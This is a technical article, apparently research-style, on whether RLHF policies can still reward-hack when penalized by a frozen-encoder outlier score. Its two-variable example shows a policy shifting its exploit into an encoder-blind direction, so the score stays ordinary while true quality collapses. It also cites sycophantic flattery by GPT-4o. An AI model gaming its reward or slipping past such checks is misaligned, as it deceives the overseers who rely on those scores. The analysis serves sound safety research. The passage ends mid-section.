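# Can a language model trained against a frozen-encoder outlier penalty still exploit its reward model?

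## The penalized objective and what exploiting it would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. During training, a second network, the reward model, scores responses in place of the human judges. The language model often finds responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. One proposed guard uses a frozen encoder, a network with fixed weights that maps text to a vector, and lowers the score of any response whose vector is unusual. The guard fails if the language model can learn to produce responses that have ordinary vectors but that the reward model still scores too highly. Searches up to December 2026 found no published experiment that trains a language model against such a penalty and then looks for such responses. The available evidence is a simplified mathematical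 model and a set of experiments that each test one part of the question.

### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preference data by having people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The language model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

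The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer. The network turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a vector of internal features $h(x,y)$, and the extra layer, the reward head, turns the features into a single score:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Training fits the scores to human choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the human choice. It depends only on differences between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. The reward model also scores text outside the limited range covered by the comparisons, but the loss does not ensure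 that those scores are right.

Policy training tends to drift into exactly that other text. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026, by Lambert's account, therefore subtract a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the instruction-following model from which the policy started:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

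The KL penalty is large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice, the reward is given once, at the end of a response, while the penalty accumulates token by token. Some teams have left the penalty out, including those behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

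### Rising scores, falling quality

The standard measurement of reward hacking comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and watched both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score, which serves here as the true reward, rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

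$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that vary with the method and the reward model. The left-hand curve describes best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that it stopped the policy earlier along the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. At a given KL divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score with no measurable gain in gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it fits the fact that the penalty measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether its text has improved.

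Experiments before and since have run into the same problem. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them; after about 150,000 training samples the two models' scores came apart. In a recent case, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language models that compare two stories. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, the policy's rating under a fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. (That evaluator is itself a stand-in, and agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs.)

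Adding preference data increases the achievable true reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Their experiments used best-of-*N* sampling and a reweighting method instead of policy training, and the results closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, so there is a case for a safeguard other than adding labels or reducing the KL budget. However, none of these experiments included an outlier penalty, so they bear only on the problem the penalty is meant to solve.

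### Scoring how unusual a response is

An outlier score measures how far a response's vector lies from the vectors of a reference set, such as responses that people have judged to be good. Usually, a pretrained encoder turns each text into a vector $e$, and a simple formula compares that vector with the reference vectors. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with three publicly available sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding, BGE-M3 and E5) to filter harmful prompts and outputs.

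The plainest score is the cosine distance to the centroid $\mu$, the average of the reference vectors:

$$s_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \mu}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

It is zero when the response points in the same direction as the average. But the average can be a poor summary of the reference set. If the set holds recipes and legal letters, the average lies between them, where there may be no reference text.

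Distance to the nearest neighbours avoids that difficulty. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all vectors to length one, sort the reference vectors by their distance from the new one and take the distance to the $k$-th:

$$s_{k\mathrm{NN}} = \left\lVert \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

For unit vectors, the squared distance equals $2(1 - \cos)$, so this score and the cosine score measure closeness in equivalent ways. The difference is that one measures closeness to an actual example and the other to an average.

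The Mahalanobis distance takes account of the reference set's shape. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the reference vectors, its square is

$$s_{\mathrm{Maha}} = (e - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e - \mu)$$

In effect, Mahalanobis distance measures each displacement in units of the reference set's spread in that direction. A shift of 1 adds 100 to the score along a direction where the reference responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 2. This scaling can make outliers much easier to detect. When Ganguly and colleagues separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones, ordinary distance from the mean gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal text; guessing gives 0.5.) On images, Mahalanobis distance can do worse than a nearest-neighbour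 score. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Sun and colleagues, with a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of outliers and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%.

The choice of encoder probably matters more than the choice of formula. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared many pairings of encoder and detector and found that detection performance depends largely on the quality of the vectors. On vectors from large language models, deep detectors did no better than nearest neighbours. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an encoder can lose information that no formula can recover. Many encoders average the vectors of a text's tokens into one. Suppose normal texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while abnormal texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to the origin, so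 every score above treats them alike.

The penalty could also fail near the centre of the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues found that the vectors of 10,000 ordinary texts, in 1,024 dimensions, lie mostly in a thin shell around their mean and almost never near it. A score that grows with distance from the mean is therefore lowest where there is almost no reference text, so a policy could lower its penalty by producing responses blander than any real one.

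### The objective

An outlier penalty is the outlier score times a positive weight $\lambda$, subtracted from the reward. Together with the KL penalty it gives the objective

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of the KL penalty. The mechanics are not exotic: *Output-Space Search* (2026) describes reinforcement learning of a language model on a distance reward computed in a frozen encoder's space, although there the aim is to steer text towards chosen targets and not to keep it typical. The setup gives no distance credit to trivial outputs and none to text that mentions the target coordinates, two shortcuts that a bare distance reward would leave open.

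The objective does not include the true reward, and each of its terms depends on different information. The reward $r$ depends on the features that the reward model extracts from the prompt and response. The outlier score $s$ depends only on the encoder vector, so two responses with the same vector receive the same penalty however much they differ in quality. If the encoder reads the response without the prompt, a fluent answer to a different question can score as typical. The KL term depends on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the text.

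A short calculation shows what follows. For an objective with only a reward and a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form, which Aouad and colleagues use in their experiments: it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Putting $r - \lambda s$ in place of the reward gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

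Now take two responses to the same prompt with equal outlier scores. In the ratio of their probabilities the penalty cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ doesn't affect the relative odds of two responses that look equally typical. Those odds depend only on the reward model and the reference model. If a scoring error gives $y_1$ an extra 0.5 of reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of producing $y_1$ rather than the other response are about 148 times the reference model's. Real training only approximates this optimum, and may never find the responses in question if the reference model almost never produces them.

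### Four kinds of response

We can sort responses by whether their encodings are typical and whether their rewards are accurate. The errors a policy can exploit are those that make the reward too high. Rewards that are too low matter less here, because training steers the policy away from those responses.

| | Reward about right | Reward too high |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical to the encoder** | Ordinary responses; the policy can learn from their scores | Exploits that the penalty leaves in place |
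| **Atypical to the encoder** | Good but unusual responses; the penalty discourages them needlessly | Exploits that the penalty discourages |

The penalty acts on the bottom row, so its benefit depends on how many of a reward model's errors fall there. Lambert's examples of over-optimized models suggest that errors fall in both rows. Repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters would probably be outliers under any reasonable encoder, but mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a badly wrong answer might not be. Flattery might not be either. Lambert recalls the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which warmly agreed, in fluent and conventional prose, with a user who claimed to be a god.

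A policy therefore exploits the penalized objective if, over the course of training, the reward model's score rises, the policy's outlier scores stay within the range of held-out reference responses, and the true reward stalls or falls. Writing strange text because the added reward exceeds the penalty does not count, since a larger $\lambda$ would fix it. The problem would be harder to fix if the policy had moved its exploits into typical-looking text. The penalty would then have become another target for the policy to satisfy, which is a second-order Goodhart effect.

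### Separate encoders and the reward model's own features

The vectors can come from an encoder trained for another purpose or from inside the reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures the cosine distance between a reward model's hidden state for each response and the average hidden state over training examples. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses the reward model's internal space, measuring the Mahalanobis distance between a policy's responses and those of the model before RLHF.

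If the penalty uses the same vector $h(x,y)$ that the reward head takes as input, two responses with identical vectors must have identical rewards, so a policy cannot raise its score without moving in the space that the penalty measures. It can still exploit cases where the reward model maps a good response and a bad one to the same features. A separate encoder gives no such guarantee. The reward may change a great deal along an encoder-blind direction, meaning a difference between responses that hardly changes their encoder vectors, and the possible error among typical responses is unbounded unless one assumes some link between the two networks. But a separate encoder may also register differences that the reward model misses. Results obtained with reward-model features therefore apply only partly to sentence encoders.

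Bai and colleagues used outlier scores in RLHF research to detect strange or harmful requests that an assistant should turn away. They computed the mean and covariance of a language model's activations on prompts from their helpfulness data, then scored new prompts with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. With no harmful examples to learn from, scores from the best layer of their 52-billion-parameter model separated harmful prompts from helpful ones with an AUROC of about 0.85; ten harmful examples raised that to 0.94. They used the score only as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data, and never as a penalty on a policy. Their prompts were fixed, but under an outlier penalty every training update favours responses with lower scores, so their detection rates may be a poor guide to how reliable the same score would be during such training.

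## Why a response can look typical to an encoder and still fool the reward model

An outlier penalty can protect the true reward only if a response's distance from the reference set limits the reward model's error on that response. A short proof shows that distance does limit the error when the outlier score, the reward model and the true reward all depend on the same features. The proof does not apply when a separate encoder is used for the outlier score, and a two-variable model shows how the penalty can then turn a useful policy into a harmful one.

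### When distance limits the error

Suppose that a reward model multiplies fixed features $h$ by weights $\hat w$, and that the true reward is also linear in $h$, with weights $w^*$. Measure the features and both rewards from their averages over the reference responses, so that an average response has $h = 0$ and a reward of zero. With $D = \hat w - w^*$ as the weight error, the reward model overrates a response by

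$$\hat r - r^* = D \cdot h$$

Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the features over the reference responses. Since $S^{1/2}S^{-1/2}$ is the identity, $D \cdot h$ equals the dot product of $S^{1/2}D$ and $S^{-1/2}h$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|D \cdot h| \;\le\; \sqrt{D^\top S D}\,\sqrt{h^\top S^{-1} h} \;=\; \lVert D\rVert_S \,\lVert h\rVert_{S^{-1}}$$

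Here $\lVert D\rVert_S$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference responses, and $\lVert h\rVert_{S^{-1}}$ is the response's Mahalanobis distance from their mean. If that error is 0.3, the reward model can overrate a response at distance 2 by at most 0.6, and one at distance 20 by at most 6.

Subtracting $c\,\lVert h\rVert_{S^{-1}}$ from the reward, with $c$ at least as large as $\lVert D\rVert_S$, therefore gives a number that never exceeds the true reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also includes a method that subtracts an uncertainty estimate large enough to keep the result at or below the true reward for every prompt and response. If a policy's average penalized reward rises above the starting policy's average true reward, its average true reward has improved too.

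In practice nobody knows $D$. The appendix of *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gets round this by considering every weight vector that is consistent with the human comparisons. A comparison carries information about the weights only through the difference between the features of the preferred response, $h_i^w$, and those of the rejected one, $h_i^l$. These differences add up to a matrix,

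$$S_{\text{cmp}} = \sum_i (h_i^w - h_i^l)(h_i^w - h_i^l)^\top$$

and standard results give a bound $\lVert \hat w - w^*\rVert_{S_{\text{cmp}}} \le \sqrt{B}$ for some constant $B$. The weight error must be small in directions where the compared responses differed a lot, and may be large elsewhere. The appendix then replaces $S_{\text{cmp}}$ with the matrix $S$ for responses from the starting model, absorbing constant factors into $B$. For each response it takes the lowest reward that any plausible weight vector would give. Cauchy–Schwarz supplies the answer:

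$$\min_{w}\; w \cdot h = \hat w \cdot h - \sqrt{B}\,\lVert h\rVert_{S^{-1}}$$

The last step is to subtract a reference vector $v$, typically the mean, from the features, so the penalty becomes a weight times the Mahalanobis distance. Optimizing the worst plausible reward in this way is called pessimism.

How much pessimism the data require depends on the number of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the weight error by $C\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for $n$ comparisons and $d$ features. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The constant grows quickly with the size of the possible rewards: a factor in it rises from about 5 to about 150 if rewards can reach 5 instead of 1. (A judge who almost always picks the same response gives little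 information about how much better it is.)

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which pessimism is essential. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best true reward by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how large the number of comparisons $n$ is. If the policy maximizes the pessimistic reward instead, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

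Their work also explains the reference vector. Suppose response A has features (1, 1) and response B has features (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them leaves the weight on the first undetermined. A's uncertainty can therefore be arbitrarily large when measured from the origin, but it is at most 1 when measured from B, because both responses have the same first feature and its contribution cancels.

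The bound uses the distance, but many penalties use its square. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives a reason for squaring it. If uncertainty about a reward is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the pessimistic reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. In the linear model, when the uncertainty about the weights is proportional to $S^{-1}$, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The formula also determines the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with $\sigma = 0.5$ has its reward reduced by 1.25.

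### Weak points even with shared features

A response can lie at a typical distance from the mean and still receive an inaccurate reward. In $d$ dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the reference responses averages $d$, so with 128 features an ordinary response lies about 11 units from the mean. That distance usually comes from small displacements in many directions, most of which hardly affect the error. A policy could keep the total at 11 but put all of it in the direction where the reward model errs most, and the reward model would then overrate its responses by 11 times the root-mean-square error. A penalty with a large enough weight still guards against this, but a cut-off at the usual range of distances would not.

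The step from $S_{\text{cmp}}$ to $S$ is also questionable because it treats the two responses in a comparison as independent draws. Both answer the same prompt, so they usually share a topic, and the comparisons provide little information about the reward head's weight on topic. But topic varies widely across the full set of reference responses, which makes $S$ large in that direction. A policy that changed the subject would therefore incur only a small penalty, even though the reward is poorly tested there. Using the covariance of the differences, as Zhu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

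Another conservative simplification in the appendix is to choose the worst weights separately for each response instead of once for the whole policy. If a policy produces features $h$ and $-h$ equally often, any weight error cancels on average, yet the penalty applies to both. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that penalizing each response separately is more conservative. It can lower the reward somewhat, but it doesn't weaken the bound.

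### When the penalty uses another encoder

If the outlier score comes from a separate encoder, the reward model's error is still $D \cdot h$, but the penalty measures a different vector, $e$. Take the best linear prediction of $h$ from $e$ over the reference responses, $h = Ae + \rho$, where $\rho$ is whatever the prediction misses. The error splits into two parts:

$$D \cdot h = (A^\top D) \cdot e \;+\; D \cdot \rho$$

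The Mahalanobis distance in the encoder's space bounds $(A^\top D) \cdot e$, by Cauchy–Schwarz, but it does not bound $D \cdot \rho$. Unless $e$ determines $\rho$ nonlinearly, responses with the same encoder vector can differ in $\rho$, and no penalty weight can correct for that difference.

The penalty would limit exploitation of the reward model if the encoder kept different responses apart. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) expresses this condition as a lower Lipschitz bound, which requires the distance between two inputs' vectors to be at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the inputs. Without this bound, an encoder can map unfamiliar inputs into regions that familiar inputs occupy, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. Distance in the encoder's space then no longer indicates uncertainty.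 That paper discusses preventing collapse by constraining the encoder during training, which is no longer possible once its weights are frozen.

Such training also has limits. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that image networks which reduce the dimension of their input cannot have both a lower and an upper Lipschitz bound. It also shows how to find collapsed pairs by changing an image in many small steps, each in a direction that barely affects the features. After $n$ steps of size $\epsilon$, the image has moved by roughly $n\epsilon$ and its features by roughly $n\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, a thousand steps of 0.01 move the image by 10 and the features by 0.1.

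This method does not carry over directly to sentence encoders because text changes a word at a time. But developers train those encoders to make cosine distance reflect similarity of meaning, which tends to make the encoders less sensitive to some differences. For example, the embedding of an answer with one wrong digit may lie very close to that of the correct answer.

### When the features miss part of the quality

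The bound can also fail when the penalty uses the reward model's own features, because true quality may depend on something they leave out. Write the true reward as $w^* \cdot h + q$, where $q$ is the missing part. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for very wide networks:

$$|r^* - \hat r| \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The matrix $M$ summarizes the features in the preference data, and the constant limits the error from whatever is not linear in $h$. The constant is dropped when comparing the uncertainty of different responses, since it is the same for all of them. However, the error itself can still vary between responses. The nonlinear part can raise the quality of one response and lower that of another, and the penalty doesn't reflect the difference.

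Training does not directly favour the worse of two responses with the same $h$, but it may do so indirectly if the quality that response lacks takes effort that could go elsewhere. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a policy that divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the policy never puts more effort into the uncovered dimensions than the ideal allocation would, and generally puts in less.

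For example, suppose that two dimensions are equally valuable, that quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the policy responds half to the evaluation and half to the real objective. If the evaluation covers only one dimension and weights it correctly, that dimension receives 80% of the effort instead of 50%, and total quality falls from 1.41 to 1.34. An outlier score might cover an additional dimension, but the result still applies as long as any dimension remains uncovered. Wang and Huang assume this gap exists, so their result doesn't determine how large it is for a given encoder.

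The loss is greater when the policy gives the missing dimensions no weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if a proxy omits some attributes and its optimization converges, the omitted attributes end at their minimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model and finds conditions under which optimizing an agent's values is catastrophic even when the agent cares about all the same attributes as people do.

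### Three conditions for an exploit

With a separate encoder, a policy can exploit the reward model without looking unusual if three conditions hold together:

- There is an encoder-blind direction.
- The reward head is wrong along that direction, so the reward rises while the true reward rises more slowly or falls.
- The policy can reach the responses in question, which means that the reference model sometimes produces them and that making them common does not cost too much KL divergence.

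The policy needs no knowledge of the encoder, because training favours any response that gains reward without a larger penalty.

Whether the policy reaches such responses depends on how strongly training optimizes. *Fragility of Value* gives an example with states between 0 and 1 and a proxy whose best state is the one people value least. The policy follows a Boltzmann distribution, which makes each state's probability proportional to an exponential of its proxy value, much like the optimal RLHF policy. Weak optimization shifts probability among the states, but nearly all of it settles on the worst one only when optimization is strong. Good results at a small KL budget may therefore be a poor guide to results at a larger one.

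### A two-variable example

Now reduce each response to two numbers, $u$ and $v$. Under the reference model they are independent and standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder registers only $u$, which makes $v$ an encoder-blind direction. The proxy reward (the reward model's score) and the true reward are

$$\hat r = u + 0.5v, \qquad r^* = u - v$$

so the reward model is right about $u$ and has the wrong sign on $v$. Training can shift the means of $u$ and $v$ to $m_u$ and $m_v$ but leaves their spread alone. The KL cost of the shift is $(m_u^2 + m_v^2)/2$. A cap of 12.5 on this cost keeps the point $(m_u, m_v)$ within 5 units of the origin.

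Without an outlier penalty, the policy maximizes the proxy reward by moving the full 5 units in the direction $(1, 0.5)$, to about $(4.47, 2.24)$. The average proxy reward is then 5.59 and the average true reward is 2.24. The reference model scores zero on both, so training has raised the true reward despite the faulty reward model.

Now subtract the penalty $u^2$, whose average is $m_u^2 + 1$. The policy maximizes

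$$m_u + 0.5\,m_v - m_u^2 - 1 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad m_u^2 + m_v^2 \le 25$$

At the best point on the edge of the circle, the slope of the objective points straight outwards. For some positive number $\kappa$,

$$1 - 2m_u = \kappa\, m_u, \qquad 0.5 = \kappa\, m_v$$

which gives $m_u = 1/(2+\kappa)$ and $m_v = 0.5/\kappa$. These values lie on the circle when $\kappa$ is about 0.100, so the optimum is about $(0.48, 4.98)$. The proxy reward is now 2.96, still well above its starting value, but the true reward is −4.50. The penalty has moved the optimization out of $u$, where the reward was accurate, and into $v$.

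These responses would look ordinary by the outlier score. A threshold that flags 5% of the reference responses flags 7.6% of the new policy's responses, compared with 99% of those from the policy trained without the penalty. Yet the new policy's average response lies almost five standard deviations from the reference mean in $v$.

A heavier penalty makes the outcome worse. With a penalty of $\lambda u^2$, the true reward reaches zero at a $\lambda$ of about 0.07, falls to −0.89 at 0.1 and approaches −5 as $\lambda$ grows. A developer who raised $\lambda$ after seeing a few remaining outliers would push the policy further towards the exploit.

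The move into $v$ depends on the KL cap. If training instead subtracts the KL divergence with a fixed weight $\beta$, the best $m_v$ is $0.5/\beta$ for any $\lambda$. This agrees with the earlier calculation that $\lambda$ does not affect the relative odds of equally typical responses. At $\beta = 0.224$, the KL divergence is 12.5 without an outlier penalty. Adding the penalty $u^2$ cuts $m_u$ from 4.47 to 0.45 and leaves $m_v$ at 2.24. The true reward still drops, from 2.24 to −1.79, because the penalty removes the improvement that was offsetting the error. The KL divergence also falls, to 2.6, and if the developers lowered $\beta$ until it returned to 12.5, the true reward would fall further, to −4.50.

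Removing any one of the three conditions keeps the true reward from falling below zero. If the encoder also registered $v$ and the penalty were $u^2 + v^2$, the policy would stop at $(0.5, 0.25)$, with a true reward of 0.25. If the reward model scored $v$ correctly, the true reward would equal the proxy reward of 2.96. If $v$ had a standard deviation of 0.1 under the reference model, the policy could shift it by only about 0.5 within the same KL budget, and the true reward would end near zero.

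### Moving the error to the other variable

If the true reward is instead $-u + 0.5v$, the reward model is right about $v$ and wrong about $u$. The reward model, the encoder and the penalty are unchanged, so training produces the same two policies as before. This time the penalty raises the true reward from −3.35 to 2.01.

| True reward | Where the reward model errs | Without penalty | With penalty $u^2$ |
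|---|---|---:|---:|
| $u - v$ | On $v$, which the encoder misses | 2.24 | −4.50 |
| $-u + 0.5v$ | On $u$, which the encoder registers | −3.35 | 2.01 |
| $0.5v$ | On $u$, which has no real value | 1.12 | 2.49 |
| $u + 0.5v$ | Nowhere | 5.59 | 2.96 |

More generally, if the true reward is $au + bv$, the penalty changes it by about $-4.00a + 2.74b$. Whether the penalty helps depends on $a$ and $b$, which are not in the training objective. A developer can't tell which row of the table applies from the proxy reward or the outlier scores, and would need an independent measure of true quality.

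The case where $u$ has no real value resembles the setting of a theorem in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). There, the true reward depends only on certain directions in feature space, and the proxy reward agrees with it in those directions but also rewards movement in others. The theorem concerns best-of-*N* sampling with a penalty based on the gap between two networks' outputs. Given enough training data and a penalty weight matched to the size of the spurious reward, the penalty improves the true reward of the chosen response, and the improvement grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$. The theorem assumes that the reward model has no error in the directions that matter for quality, so its guarantee doesn't cover the harmful version of the two-variable example, where the error lies in one of those directions.

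### What the example leaves out

Real encoders rarely miss a variable entirely. If $u$ and $v$ were correlated in the reference responses, shifting $v$ while holding $u$ fixed would produce unusual combinations and use more of the KL budget. At a correlation of 0.9, the budget of 12.5 would allow $v$ to shift by only 2.18, compared with 5 when the two are independent. Real responses also vary in far more than two ways, and an encoder may capture many of them only partially. That could make exploits harder, but it also gives the policy more possible exploits to find.

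The example also holds the spread of the policy's responses fixed. A policy that could change this spread would concentrate its responses around $u = 0$, where the penalty is lowest. With $\beta = 0.224$ and the penalty $u^2$, the standard deviation of $u$ would shrink from 1 to about 0.32. A developer who compared the distribution of outlier scores with the reference distribution might notice that the responses were too typical, even though no single response looked suspicious.

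Both rewards in the example are linear, so an error in $v$ keeps growing as the policy moves. A real reward model's error might level off or change sign. The calculation also goes directly to the best policy, whereas real training might never produce a blind direction that requires a rare combination of words. One that involves a common habit, such as sounding more certain, could appear in the first batch.

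## Best-of-N sampling with a frozen sentence encoder

The closest published match to the penalized objective is a variant of best-of-*N* sampling, which selects responses instead of training a policy. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) scores each response by its reward-model score plus a term for its similarity to the other samples, measured with a frozen sentence encoder. The method is called MBR-BoN, after minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which uses no reward model and picks the response that is most similar on average to the rest.

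### The formula

Let $Y$ be the set of $N$ samples for a prompt $x$, and let $e(y)$ be the encoder's vector for response $y$. MBR-BoN selects

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y}\left[\hat r(x,y) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in Y}\cos\big(e(y), e(y')\big)\right]$$

The encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, a publicly available model. Suppose response A has a reward of 1.0 and an average similarity of 0.6, while response B has a reward of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.9. A wins by 1.30 to 1.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$, but B wins by 1.7 to 1.6 at $\lambda = 1$. Adding the similarity bonus leads to the same choice as subtracting $\lambda$ times the average cosine distance, so the bonus works as an outlier penalty.

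The penalty is also nearly the same as the cosine distance to a centroid. If $m$ is the average of the samples' vectors after scaling each to length one, the average similarity of $y$ to the samples equals $\lVert m\rVert \cos(e(y), m)$. $\lVert m\rVert$ is the square root of the average similarity over all pairs of samples. When that average is 0.81, $\lVert m\rVert$ is 0.9, and when it is 0.25, $\lVert m\rVert$ is 0.5, so the penalty is weaker on prompts where the model's answers vary a lot.

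The reference set here is the model's own answers to the same prompt, not responses that people have approved. An answer to a different question would probably stand out, but a fault that most of the samples share would count as typical, and the regularizer would favour answers that have it.

### Why the regularizer is a Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, where the cost of each move is the amount moved times the distance. Let one distribution put all its probability on the selected response $y$, and let the other give each of the $N$ samples a probability of $1/N$. Only one plan is possible, which is to move $1/N$ from $y$ to every sample. With cosine distance as the cost, the total is

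$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in Y}\Big(1 - \cos\big(e(y), e(y')\big)\Big)$$

This is one minus the average similarity, so maximizing the similarity minimizes the Wasserstein distance.

The equality depends on selecting a single response. A policy that copied the reference distribution exactly would have a Wasserstein distance of zero from it, but would still incur a penalty because its responses differ from one another. If the average similarity over all pairs were 0.64, the average penalty would be 0.36. The policy could lower that penalty by producing only the most central response. Unlike training against the true Wasserstein distance, training against the per-response score would therefore encourage blandness.

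Jinnai and colleagues also checked the regularizer empirically by drawing 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, reducing the encoder vectors to their principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), and measuring each response's distance from the centre. This distance correlated with the average similarity at −0.57 with two components, −0.75 with five and −0.85 with ten. The components come from the same encoder as the similarities, so these results confirm that the regularizer favours central vectors but do not show whether the encoder captures the differences that matter for quality.

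A response's log probability under the language model correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with its distance from the centre. Probability depends on exact wording, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as unrelated outcomes, even though an encoder would place them close together. This supports treating the outlier penalty and the KL penalty as separate constraints.

### Results with a gold reward model

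Jinnai and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, and on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. For each prompt, they sampled up to 128 responses from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model or from the smaller Dolly model. They used three public reward models (SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST) as proxies and a stronger one, Eurus, for the gold score. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' rank correlations with Eurus were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40, where 1 means identical rankings.

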